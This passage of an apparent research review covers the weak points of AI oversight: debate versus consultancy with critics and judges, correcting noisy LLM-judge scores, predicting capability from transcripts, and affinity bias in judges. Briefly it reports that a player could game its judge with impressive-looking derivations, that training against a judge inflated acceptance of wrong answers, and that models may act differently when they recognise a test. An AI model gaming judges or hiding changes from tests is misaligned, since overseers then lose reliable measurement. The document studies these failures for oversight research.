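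The tasks came from the CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2 datasets. CodeContests+ contains competitive programming problems, and a program is correct if it passes hidden tests. An ARC-AGI-2 answer has to match a grid of coloured cells exactly.

Most answers were correct, so accuracy would flatter a judge that approved everything. The researchers instead used macro-F1, which gives approvals and rejections equal weight. For each kind of verdict,

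F1 = 2c/(2c + e)

where c is the number of correct verdicts of that kind and e is the number of wrong verdicts of both kinds. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. For example, out of about 1,000 answers, the largest Qwen critic rightly approved 702, rightly rejected 192 and made 107 mistakes. Its F1 is 0.93 for approvals and 0.78 for rejections, so its macro-F1 is 0.86. If a player is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that approves every answer is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

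The table shows how much higher the judge's macro-F1 was after debate than after consultancy, in points out of 100. The solve rates follow from the published verdict counts.

| Player and critic | Judge | Tasks | Player's solve rate | Gain from debate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
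| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Solo solve rates for all models and tasks ranged from 10% to 75%, so some judges could solve very few of the tasks themselves.

Most of the gain came from rejecting more wrong answers. Approvals of wrong answers fell from 27.7% of all verdicts to 18.5% for Opus, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen pair. Rejections of correct answers changed by less than three points. This pattern partly depends on the baseline, because a player that defends its own answer makes the judge more likely to approve it. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it had the opposite problem, and 21.0% of its verdicts were rejections of correct answers. A single critique reduced this to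 0.8%.

The rebuttals added almost nothing. On the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of tasks. Rebuttals may matter more in training. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning and limited it to 50 words, its verdicts held up better during training if Alice could reply to Bob. Without those limits, the reply made no difference.

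A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges with a more even mix of verdicts, which debate tends to produce. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect was small. Random guessing at the larger Qwen judge's approval rates would score 49.8 in debate and 48.7 in consultancy, a difference of one point, compared with the 14 they observed. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points on the three successful pairings and by about one point on the other two.

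### Three candidate predictors

The next table compares three obvious measures: how good the judge is on its own, how much better the critic is at checking answers than at solving tasks, and how much better the critic is at checking than the judge. "Judge alone" is the judge's macro-F1 when it sees only the task and the answer, and "critic minus judge" is the critic's macro-F1 minus that score. The last column shows how much one critique, without rebuttals, improved on the judge alone.

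| Player and judge | Judge alone | Critic's checking accuracy minus its solve rate | Critic minus judge | Gain from one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 66 | +16 | +19 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 72 | +28 | +18 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 62 | +18 | +12 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 73 | +11 | +1 | +2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 79 | +12 | −6 | −1.6 |

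The judge's solo score poorly predicts whether a critic will help. The three judges that benefited had the lowest macro-F1, but only one point separates Gemini 3 Flash from Qwen3-4B. Accuracy doesn't separate the judges that benefited from those that didn't, because Qwen3-4B (75%) falls between Opus 4.5 (63%) and Gemini 3 Flash (76%). Elasky and colleagues say that debate helps once the judge is above a capability threshold, but such a threshold is hard to see in these scores.

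They also dismiss the gap between checking and solving, because it was large on all five pairings, including the two where debate failed. They are right that knowing only whether the critic checks better than it solves would not separate the failures from the successes. However, the published counts show that the gap was larger on every successful pairing than on either failed one. The smallest difference, between the larger Qwen pair and gpt-oss, is under four points and could be due to chance. The evidence against this predictor is therefore weaker than they suggest. Its main problem is that nobody could say in advance how large a gap is enough.

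The critic's lead over the judge has a natural cut-off at zero. It also ranks the five pairings in the same order as the gain from one critique, whereas the gap between checking and solving ranks Gemini first and the larger Qwen pair third. Some of the agreement between the critic's lead and the gain is automatic, because both columns subtract the judge's solo score. If that score is low by chance, both will look too large.

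The two gaps can disagree because a critic's advantage over its own solving ability doesn't account for how many wrong answers the judge catches alone. For gpt-oss, 32.4% of all answers were wrong. The critic caught 15.1 percentage points of these and wrongly rejected few correct answers, so it was much better at checking than at solving. But the judge alone had already caught 19.4 points. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge alone caught 9.4 points and the critic caught 19.2.

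In all five pairings the critic is larger or newer than the judge, so ranking the models by general ability would have put the critic ahead every time. But on gpt-oss, the critic was worse than the judge at the relevant task.

### Changing the judge and keeping the critic

Comparing five pairings can't show that the critic's lead causes the gain, because the models and tasks change as well. A further experiment on code comes closer, because it kept the answers and critiques from Qwen3.5-122B fixed and changed only the judge or its prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the player's defence and work through an example itself. The simpler prompt left these instructions out.

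| Judge | Prompt | Judge alone | Critic minus judge | Gain from one critique | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 66.1 | +19 | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 74.6 | +11 | +10.1 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 78.8 | +7 | +5.7 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.1 | +5 | +4.6 | +3.3 |

In every row, the judge scored about 85 after reading the critique, just below the critic's 86. Its gain was therefore almost equal to the initial gap between their scores.

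Changing the prompt nearly halved the gap without changing either model. Elasky and colleagues treat the 7.3-point gain as the more robust estimate for this pairing, since a poor prompt had inflated the original one. In the last two rows, the player, critic and judge are all the same model, so the general capability gap is zero, yet the critic still had a lead over the judge and a critique still helped. The critic–judge gap therefore depends on the models' roles and prompts as well as the models themselves, and a developer who rewrites the judge's prompt should measure it again.

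A simpler prompt lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20B by 2 to 7 points, partly because the judge produced more verdicts that the program could not read.

### Does the judge check what the critic claims?

Elasky and colleagues add another condition, that the judge must check the claims in the critique. A judge that only summarises the critique could repeat its mistakes or ignore its best point. In one example, a critic correctly identified an input on which a program failed. The gpt-oss judge wrongly described the code as having a special case for that input, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

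To measure this, they had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. These are the shares of correct verdicts in which it had:

| Judge | Consultancy | Debate | One critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

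The drop for gpt-oss is far too large to be sampling error, although no person had checked the reviewer's labels. But the two judges that stopped checking also had critics with no real lead over them. That is enough to explain both failures, because even a judge that checked every claim would have gained little from those critics. A better test would pair a clearly superior critic with a judge that doesn't check, or an equal critic with a judge that does.

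The successful judges may not have been very independent either. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because critics make more mistakes on harder tasks. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably "rubber stamping" the critic, which is hard to reconcile with a 98% checking rate. Perhaps the judge wrote out its own checks but took its conclusions from the critic. This works well if the critic is trying to be right, but would be dangerous if it isn't.

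Kenton and colleagues provide better evidence that being better than the judge at checking solutions isn't enough for a critic to help. Their critic could classify solutions accurately but struggled to persuade the judge.

### Solving and checking in other experiments

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) also compared eight models, using GPT-5.4 as the reference, and found that they differed much more in solving problems than in checking answers. The share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99% across the models, while GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of their verdicts on other answers. However, agreement with a stronger model does not guarantee that a verdict is right.

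Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models and found that the link between a model's solving ability and how well it checks answers depends on the problem's difficulty. On easy problems, solving ability made little difference. On problems of medium difficulty, checking improved steadily with solving ability, and on hard ones it improved only once solving ability passed a threshold. They also found that mistakes by stronger players were harder to detect. As a player improves, its judge and critic will probably both miss more of its mistakes, and the gap between them could widen or narrow, so a measurement made with last year's player may be out of date.

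*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of checking as "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Better solvers were more accurate checkers, but they gained no more from checking their own answers and were more likely to approve wrong answers from their own model family. This tendency may have limited the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, since each critic checked the work of the same model as itself. The critics' most common mistake was approving a wrong answer, which happened on 7% to 20% of tasks.

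### How far the result reaches

Five pairings are very few for choosing a predictor. A measure with no connection to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two, and the researchers considered several measures. Both failures were on code and both puzzle pairings succeeded, so the type of task may explain part of the pattern. The experiments could also have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points on the two pairings that showed none.

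In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems for the three pairings they had tested on code. The result now depends heavily on the baseline:

| Player and judge | Debate minus consultancy | Debate minus judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +15.5 | +4.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +6.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −5.0 |

They count gpt-oss as a success on mathematics, but debate only restored its judge's score after consultancy had lowered it from 75.0 to 68.2. Showing the judge only the answer would have given the same result. On code and puzzles, the split between successes and failures is the same whether debate is compared with consultancy or with the answer alone.

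A program can check the answers to all the tasks, but such checks can be unreliable. The researchers had earlier used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and found that debate made judges much worse. They blamed faulty instructions and tests, and an automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. If a test wrongly fails a good program, a critic that defends the program is scored as wrong, and the measured gap is wrong too.

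They recommend that developers measure the critic's lead on a small labelled sample before relying on debate. This is practical for code, where tests can supply the labels. For research proposals or long-term plans, someone would have to judge which answers were right, and a developer who could do that reliably would have less need for the critic.

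## Can a weaker judge measure how far ahead a player is?

The measurements described so far needed an answer key, human votes or a game with clear rules. Without these, a developer can count how often the judge approves the player's answers. The count is usually wrong, but statistics can sometimes correct it.

### How a judge's errors shrink differences

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a share θ of a player's answers is right, the judge accepts a share

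p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The first term counts the right answers it accepts and the second counts the wrong ones.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, estimated both rates for 14 models. Each model wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and each then judged whether the feedback from all 14 was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, which took about 200 hours for five of them. Most judges had a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity below 25%. A judge with exactly these rates would give the following scores:

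| Player's true accuracy | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% |
| 50% | 85.5% |
| 70% | 89.7% |
| 90% | 93.9% |
| 100% | 96.0% |

The 20-point difference between the second and third players shrinks to 4.2 points because it is multiplied by Youden's J, which equals q₁ + q₀ − 1, or 0.21 here. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

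This judge overrates most players but underrates the very best, those whose true accuracy is above 94.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula for this crossover point as (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁).

Overall accuracy didn't reveal the low specificity, because only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid. General ratings didn't reveal it either, since some models with high Arena ratings were poor at rejecting invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, at 53.5%, but the lowest sensitivity, at 83.8%. Jain and colleagues count it among the models that struggled as judges, but its J was 0.37, so it would preserve differences between players better than the judge in the table.

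### Correcting the score

If both error rates are known, solving the equation for θ recovers the true accuracy:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the judge in the table, a score of 85.5% becomes (0.855 + 0.25 − 1)/0.21 = 0.5, and a score of 89.7% becomes 0.7.

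However, dividing by 0.21 also multiplies any error in the score by almost five. With 1,000 judged answers, a score of 85.5% has a margin of error of about ±2 points, and the corrected accuracy has a margin of about ±10 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J². For a player that is 50% accurate, about 11 verdicts from this judge carry as much information as one true label, even if the judge's error rates are known exactly.

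The developer has to estimate those rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers with true labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* finds that the correction reliably reduces bias only once this set is large enough. If the judge has the same accuracy q on right and wrong answers, that takes roughly 2q/(2q − 1)² labels. This is about 3 labels when q = 90% and 110 when q = 55%, though a precise estimate needs many more.

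### When the error rates differ between players

Labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new player. Jain and colleagues did this with all 14 judges together, fitting 14 player accuracies and 28 error rates to the 196 acceptance rates. With labels for five players, the largest error in a player's estimated accuracy was 1.2 points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. However, five of the six labelled players had true accuracies between 92.8% and 95.4%, so errors of 1.2 points could still reverse the order of most pairs among those five.

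The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every player, which the researchers call a strong assumption. It is especially doubtful when one player is much more capable than another. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect, so a judge's specificity may fall as players improve.

Suppose that the judge in the table rejects only 20% of the wrong answers from the 70% player, instead of 25%. It now accepts 91.2% of that player's answers, and the correction turns this into 77%. The measured lead over the 50% player is 27 points instead of 20. In general, if a player's sensitivity and specificity differ from the assumed rates by δ₁ and δ₀, the error in the corrected accuracy is

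[θδ₁ − (1 − θ)δ₀]/J

The mismatch adds only 1.5 points to the raw score, but dividing by J makes it about 7.

Using the same error rates for two players also means their corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. If J is positive and the raw scores put the wrong player ahead, the correction can only make the mistake larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this when comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last method, prediction-powered inference, is explained below.

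| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both players | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The result of −33.0 matches what we would get by applying Qwen's error rates to both models. It had the wrong sign, and its 95% interval, from −49.3 to −19.4, excluded zero. Measuring the error rates separately for each model widened the interval to between −63.5 and +52.8, which includes zero but is too wide to be useful.

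The same failure occurred with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B. Both judges were larger than the players, so choosing a bigger judge doesn't guarantee stable error rates.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each player and the difference in J between players, with confidence intervals for both. These checks would have clearly indicated a problem in biology. In mathematics, they looked fairly good because the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead when the players were practically tied. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead lets the error rates vary between kinds of output.

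In an extreme case, a judge can rank players in exactly the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for questions with two possible answers, when the judge uses its own answers as the key. Suppose the judge is 80% accurate and every player is right wherever the judge is. Any further correct answer a player gives disagrees with the judge's and is marked wrong. A player that is 85% accurate therefore scores 95%, one that is 90% accurate scores 90%, and a perfect player scores 80%.

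Real models don't improve this neatly. Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the MMLU exam questions, judged ten leading models of mid-2024 on the same questions. It scrambled their order but did not fully reverse it.

### Why correction saves at most half the labels

A safer approach is to collect some true labels for the player being measured. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average verdict on a large set of answers, then adds the average difference between the true label and the verdict on a smaller labelled set. For example, if the judge's verdicts average five points too high on the labelled answers, the method subtracts five points from the overall score.

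This estimate is unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are. Chen and colleagues also proved that it has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples. A refined version gives the verdicts less weight when they are uninformative, so a bad judge does little harm. Fiedler's comparison used this version, which came closest to the truth in mathematics. In biology it found the right leader but estimated the lead at about three times its true size.

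Suppose at least half of the judge's verdicts are right, but that share is no higher than the share of the player's answers that are right. Dorner and colleagues proved that, in this case, no unbiased method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

Suppose a player answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A judge that is no more accurate than the player makes at least 200 mistakes when grading those answers. If it catches all 200 wrong answers, its mistakes must all be rejections of right answers, so it rejects at least 200 of those too. If it catches only 150 wrong answers, the 50 it misses count as mistakes, and it must also reject at least 150 right answers. Either way, an answer that the judge rejects is at least as likely to be right as wrong.

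In the best case for the judge, the 600 accepted answers are all correct, and the 400 rejected answers are split evenly between correct and wrong. Knowing the verdict reduces the variance of an answer's correctness from 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance, so that number also falls by a factor of 1.6. To measure this player's accuracy to within three points, a developer would need about 680 labels without the judge and at least 430 with it.

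The same calculation gives a maximum saving factor of 2b for a player with accuracy b, which approaches two only as b approaches one. Dorner and colleagues express the limit using ρ, the correlation between verdicts and true labels. The saving factor can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), and ρ² is at most one half under their assumption.

They also calculated the maximum saving for real judges. On MMLU, it stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose between pairs of chatbot answers, the saving sometimes came close to two. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving slightly, but not above two when the player was stronger than the judge.

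The theorem's limit does not apply in every case. It assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample, though choosing them more cleverly rarely gained more than a factor of two in the researchers' tests. Tasks where checking is easier than solving are a more promising exception. The limit depends on how accurate the judge's verdicts are compared with the player's answers, so a judge can exceed the limit even if it is worse than the player at solving the task. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the player, with ε below 1, prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε.

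In the puzzle experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judges' verdicts were right more often than the players' answers. The upper limit on savings is about 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.5 as judge and about 3.1 with Gemini 3 Flash, but actual savings could be much smaller.

A developer could reduce the number of labels further by reusing error rates measured on older players, but the estimate would no longer be guaranteed to be unbiased. For a player near the frontier, the developer can either buy new labels or assume that the older error rates still apply, in which case the estimate will be badly wrong if they don't.

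### Judging how a player solves easy problems

In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), judges read transcripts of correct solutions and use them to predict how well each model will do on harder problems. The original problems have become too easy to separate the best models, but they already have answer keys, so the judges don't have to decide whether an answer is right.

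The researchers simulated this with past models. To predict the abilities of eight models released in one half-year, they used models from the previous half-year as references and as judges:

1. They called a problem saturated if the three strongest reference models had all solved it, and sampled up to 100 saturated problems in each field.
2. One of those three models acted as the judge. It read two correct transcripts for the same problem, one from a new model and one from a reference model, and chose the one that seemed to come from the more capable model. It saw each pair in both orders.
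3. Comparisons between reference models, whose abilities were known, showed how the judge's preferences related to differences in ability.
4. The researchers used this relationship to estimate each new model's ability, then checked it against results on the harder problems, scored with item response theory.

The third step fits a slope, k, that relates the difference in two models' ability to the log-odds that the judge prefers the more capable one. If the judge prefers a new model to a reference model in 75% of comparisons, the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.1. Dividing by a k of 0.8 would put the new model about 1.4 units ahead. The final estimate combines many such comparisons and pulls the result towards the average ability of the reference models.

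The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. This table compares the mean squared error with that of a baseline, which gives every new model the average ability of the reference models:

| Field | Baseline | Comparing transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

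An average squared error of 0.26 means that a typical estimate was off by about half a unit, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline. Asking the judge to rate one transcript at a time from 1 to 10 was much less accurate, with an error of 1.01. On the paper's main statistical test, which also depends on how stable the predictions are, comparing transcripts was significantly better than the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity.

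The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress. In coding, the average model of early 2026 was about one unit more capable than the average model of late 2025. A forecast that extended the recent trend would have been harder to beat.

The most relevant result for weak judges is that this method's error didn't grow as new models moved further ahead of the strongest reference model, while the other methods' errors did. But the leads were modest. By the paper's overall ability estimates, no new model in the main test was more than about 0.9 units ahead of the strongest earlier one, or about 150 Elo points if one unit is worth the 174 points given earlier. The method also beat the baseline for all six proprietary models tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the judge couldn't see their reasoning.

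The method failed badly when reasoning models first appeared in early 2025. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of five such models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error was 6.20 for those five and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Across all eight, comparing transcripts had an error of 3.97, worse than the baseline's 3.41.

The unfamiliar reasoning text doesn't fully explain the error for the reasoning models. When the researchers hid that text, the error fell only to 3.37, and the change wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that there had been a change in how a transcript's appearance relates to its writer's capability.

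The size of the gap may also have contributed. The five reasoning models were 0.8 to 1.5 units ahead of the strongest model of late 2024 in mathematics, while the three ordinary models were at most 0.2 ahead. The two groups therefore differed in both kind and capability, and this test can't separate the two explanations. Still, the result makes the flat error in the main test less reassuring, because most of the gaps there were smaller.

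One example suggests that the judges may have been rewarding the appearance of rigor. Two models solved a physics problem, and the judge preferred the more capable model, whose derivation was longer, in both presentation orders. It chose that solution because it looked more rigorous, and both times it missed a mathematical slip in the derivation. A player that learned to add impressive derivations could probably raise its estimated ability without solving harder problems.

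Collecting more transcripts doesn't necessarily correct this kind of error. In mathematics in early 2026, estimates got worse as the judge saw more problems. Removing the strongest reference models harmed the estimates much more than removing the weakest.

### Comparing two versions of the same model

Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a judge needn't be as capable as the model it scores when a developer only needs to know whether the model has changed. If the judge makes the same errors on the old and new versions, those errors cancel in the comparison. Kaplan studies disposition, such as whether a model accepts being stopped, rather than ability, but the argument applies to any trait that a judge can score.

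For yes-or-no verdicts, the equation at the start of the section makes this precise. With constant error rates, the difference between the two scores is

p_new − p_old = J(θ_new − θ_old)

Subtracting one score from the other cancels the false acceptances that inflate both. If the model hasn't changed, the expected difference is zero, even with a poor judge. If it has changed, the expected difference has the right direction as long as J is positive, but it is smaller than the real change. The judge with a J of 0.21 would report a 20-point improvement as 4.2 points, so it could show that the model had improved but not by how much.

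Kaplan fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful, and then tested the approach on them. As a check, Kaplan compared two samples from the same model and found no difference beyond noise. With 30 questions on each trait, the method could detect changes of 3 to 11 percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

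The check can't show that the judge's errors stay constant when a model changes, because both samples came from the same model. The experiments also didn't test a clearly weaker judge. One of the judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is presumably far more capable than either small model.

A judge's error rates are least likely to stay constant when the new version of the player has trained against that judge. In Zhou's school mathematics experiment, the judge accepted more and more answers although the player's accuracy barely changed. If the judge accepted every right answer throughout, its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejected, fell from 35% to about 8%. The player's score rose mainly because the judge accepted more wrong answers.

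Kaplan states that the method can't detect a change that lies entirely within the judge's blind spots or that none of the questions address. A scale can also hide a change when most answers already get the highest mark. When Qwen reasoned before answering, 97% of the replies from the version trained only on correct advice received the highest mark, and the version trained on 75% harmful advice scored about the same. When Qwen answered without reasoning, a separate classifier found that the share of acceptable answers on one trait was 30 percentage points lower for the version trained on harmful advice.

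The second limit, which Kaplan considers more serious, is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A more capable judge wouldn't solve this, because the behaviour it needs to see never appears in the answers. Kaplan's questions averaged 6 out of 7 on a rating of how test-like they were. The most test-like questions showed no more or less change than the others, which is some evidence that recognition didn't distort these results. But Kaplan didn't test any model that had a reason to hide a change.

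## Do judges favour players that resemble them?

In Fiedler's comparison of two small models, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones much better for one player than for the other. Such a difference could arise because a judge shares more mistakes with some players than with others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher scores to players that resembled them, even at equal accuracy. They call this affinity bias, after human recruiters' tendency to prefer candidates with skills like their own. Some leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking so that it can't favour itself, but the judge may still favour models that resemble it.

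### Measuring likeness

Counting how often two models agree is a poor measure of likeness, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. If two models are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, both will still be right on 81% of the questions. An older measure called error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020 for comparing image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

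k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. The share expected by chance, c_exp, is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) for models with accuracies a₁ and a₂. The result is 0 if the models' mistakes overlap as much as they would by chance, and 1 if they overlap completely.

Goel and colleagues keep this ratio but change what goes into it. Their measure is chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, with the symbol κ_p:

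- Observed agreement is the average over all questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o), where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o.
- Chance agreement is p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(n − 1), where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options.
- CAPA is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

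Observed agreement is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. If only the models' final answers are available, each chosen option gets a probability of 1, and p̄ is the model's accuracy.

Two models that are each 70% accurate on four-option questions have a chance agreement of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 0.52. If they give the same answer to 80% of the questions, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.52)/0.48, or 0.58. If they agree on 60%, their CAPA is 0.17.

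Unlike error consistency, CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Suppose two models get the same half of the questions right and always choose different wrong options on the other half. Their error consistency is 1, the same as for two identical models, but with four options per question their CAPA is only 0.25. The difference matters for judging because a judge that would choose wrong answer B has no reason to accept wrong answer C.

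CAPA also accounts for the models' confidence, which a comparison of final answers would miss. If one model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, the models choose different answers even though their probabilities are almost identical.

However, because CAPA uses probabilities, it depends on confidence as well as similarity. For example, if a model gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every question, its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Its chance agreement is also 0.52, so its CAPA with the copy is zero.

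*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) raises a further problem with models that approve or reject items. If the models approve different shares of the items, equal agreement scores can correspond to very different error correlations. The paper recommends using agreement measures only for preliminary screening, then using labelled examples to measure the error correlation separately for good and bad items.

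### How bias can arise without favouritism

Suppose a judge is 70% accurate on four-option questions and accepts a player's answer only if it matches the judge's own. It judges two players that are each 60% accurate. One player makes many of the same errors as the judge, while the other's errors are unrelated to the judge's.

| | Shares the judge's errors | Has unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Player and judge both right | 55% | 42% |
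| Both give the same wrong answer | 20% | 4% |
| Judge's score for the player | 75% | 46% |
| CAPA with the judge | 0.54 | 0 |

The scores differ by 29 points although the players are equally accurate. The judge applies the same rule to both and doesn't need to be told who wrote which answer. Affinity bias is inevitable for a judge like this because its score for a player is the observed agreement in the CAPA formula. At this accuracy, each extra 0.1 of CAPA adds 5.4 points to the score.

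The judge overrates the similar player by 15 points and underrates the dissimilar one by 14, mostly by rejecting right answers that it couldn't have given itself. But its verdicts on the dissimilar player are more informative. It accepts 70% of that player's right answers and rejects 90% of the wrong ones, for a Youden's J of 0.60. For the similar player, it accepts 92% of the right answers but rejects only half of the wrong ones, so J is 0.42. Correcting the scores would therefore require separate error rates for each player.

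Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this matching rule to real answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They used the most accurate model from each provider as a judge. Every judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate more accurate ones. Some judges overrated models from their own provider by especially large amounts. Writing style can't explain this, because the comparison used only the chosen options.

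### Nine judges and 39 players

A judge that reads a full written answer may be persuaded by it, so it may not behave like the matching rule. Goel and colleagues tested such judges on 8,707 exam questions from MMLU-Pro. Each of 39 players answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers calculated accuracy and CAPA from the multiple-choice answers and gave the free-text answers to nine judges. The judges saw neither the options nor the correct answer, so they had to mark each response right or wrong from their own knowledge.

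The correlation between a judge's scores and its likeness to the players averaged 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, since more accurate players deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were lower but still statistically significant for all nine judges:

| Judge | Correlation between score and likeness, controlling for accuracy |
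|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 |

Squaring these correlations shows that a player's similarity to the judge accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy does not explain. The share is highest for the five smallest judges, so this is a particular concern for weak judges.

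In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama 3.1 70B. Their measured multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51% respectively, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order.

These results don't prove that likeness causes the higher scores. Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do that. The control for accuracy is also imperfect because it uses multiple-choice results, while the judges read free text. Some of the effect attributed to likeness could therefore come from ability that the multiple-choice test missed.

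### Self-preference

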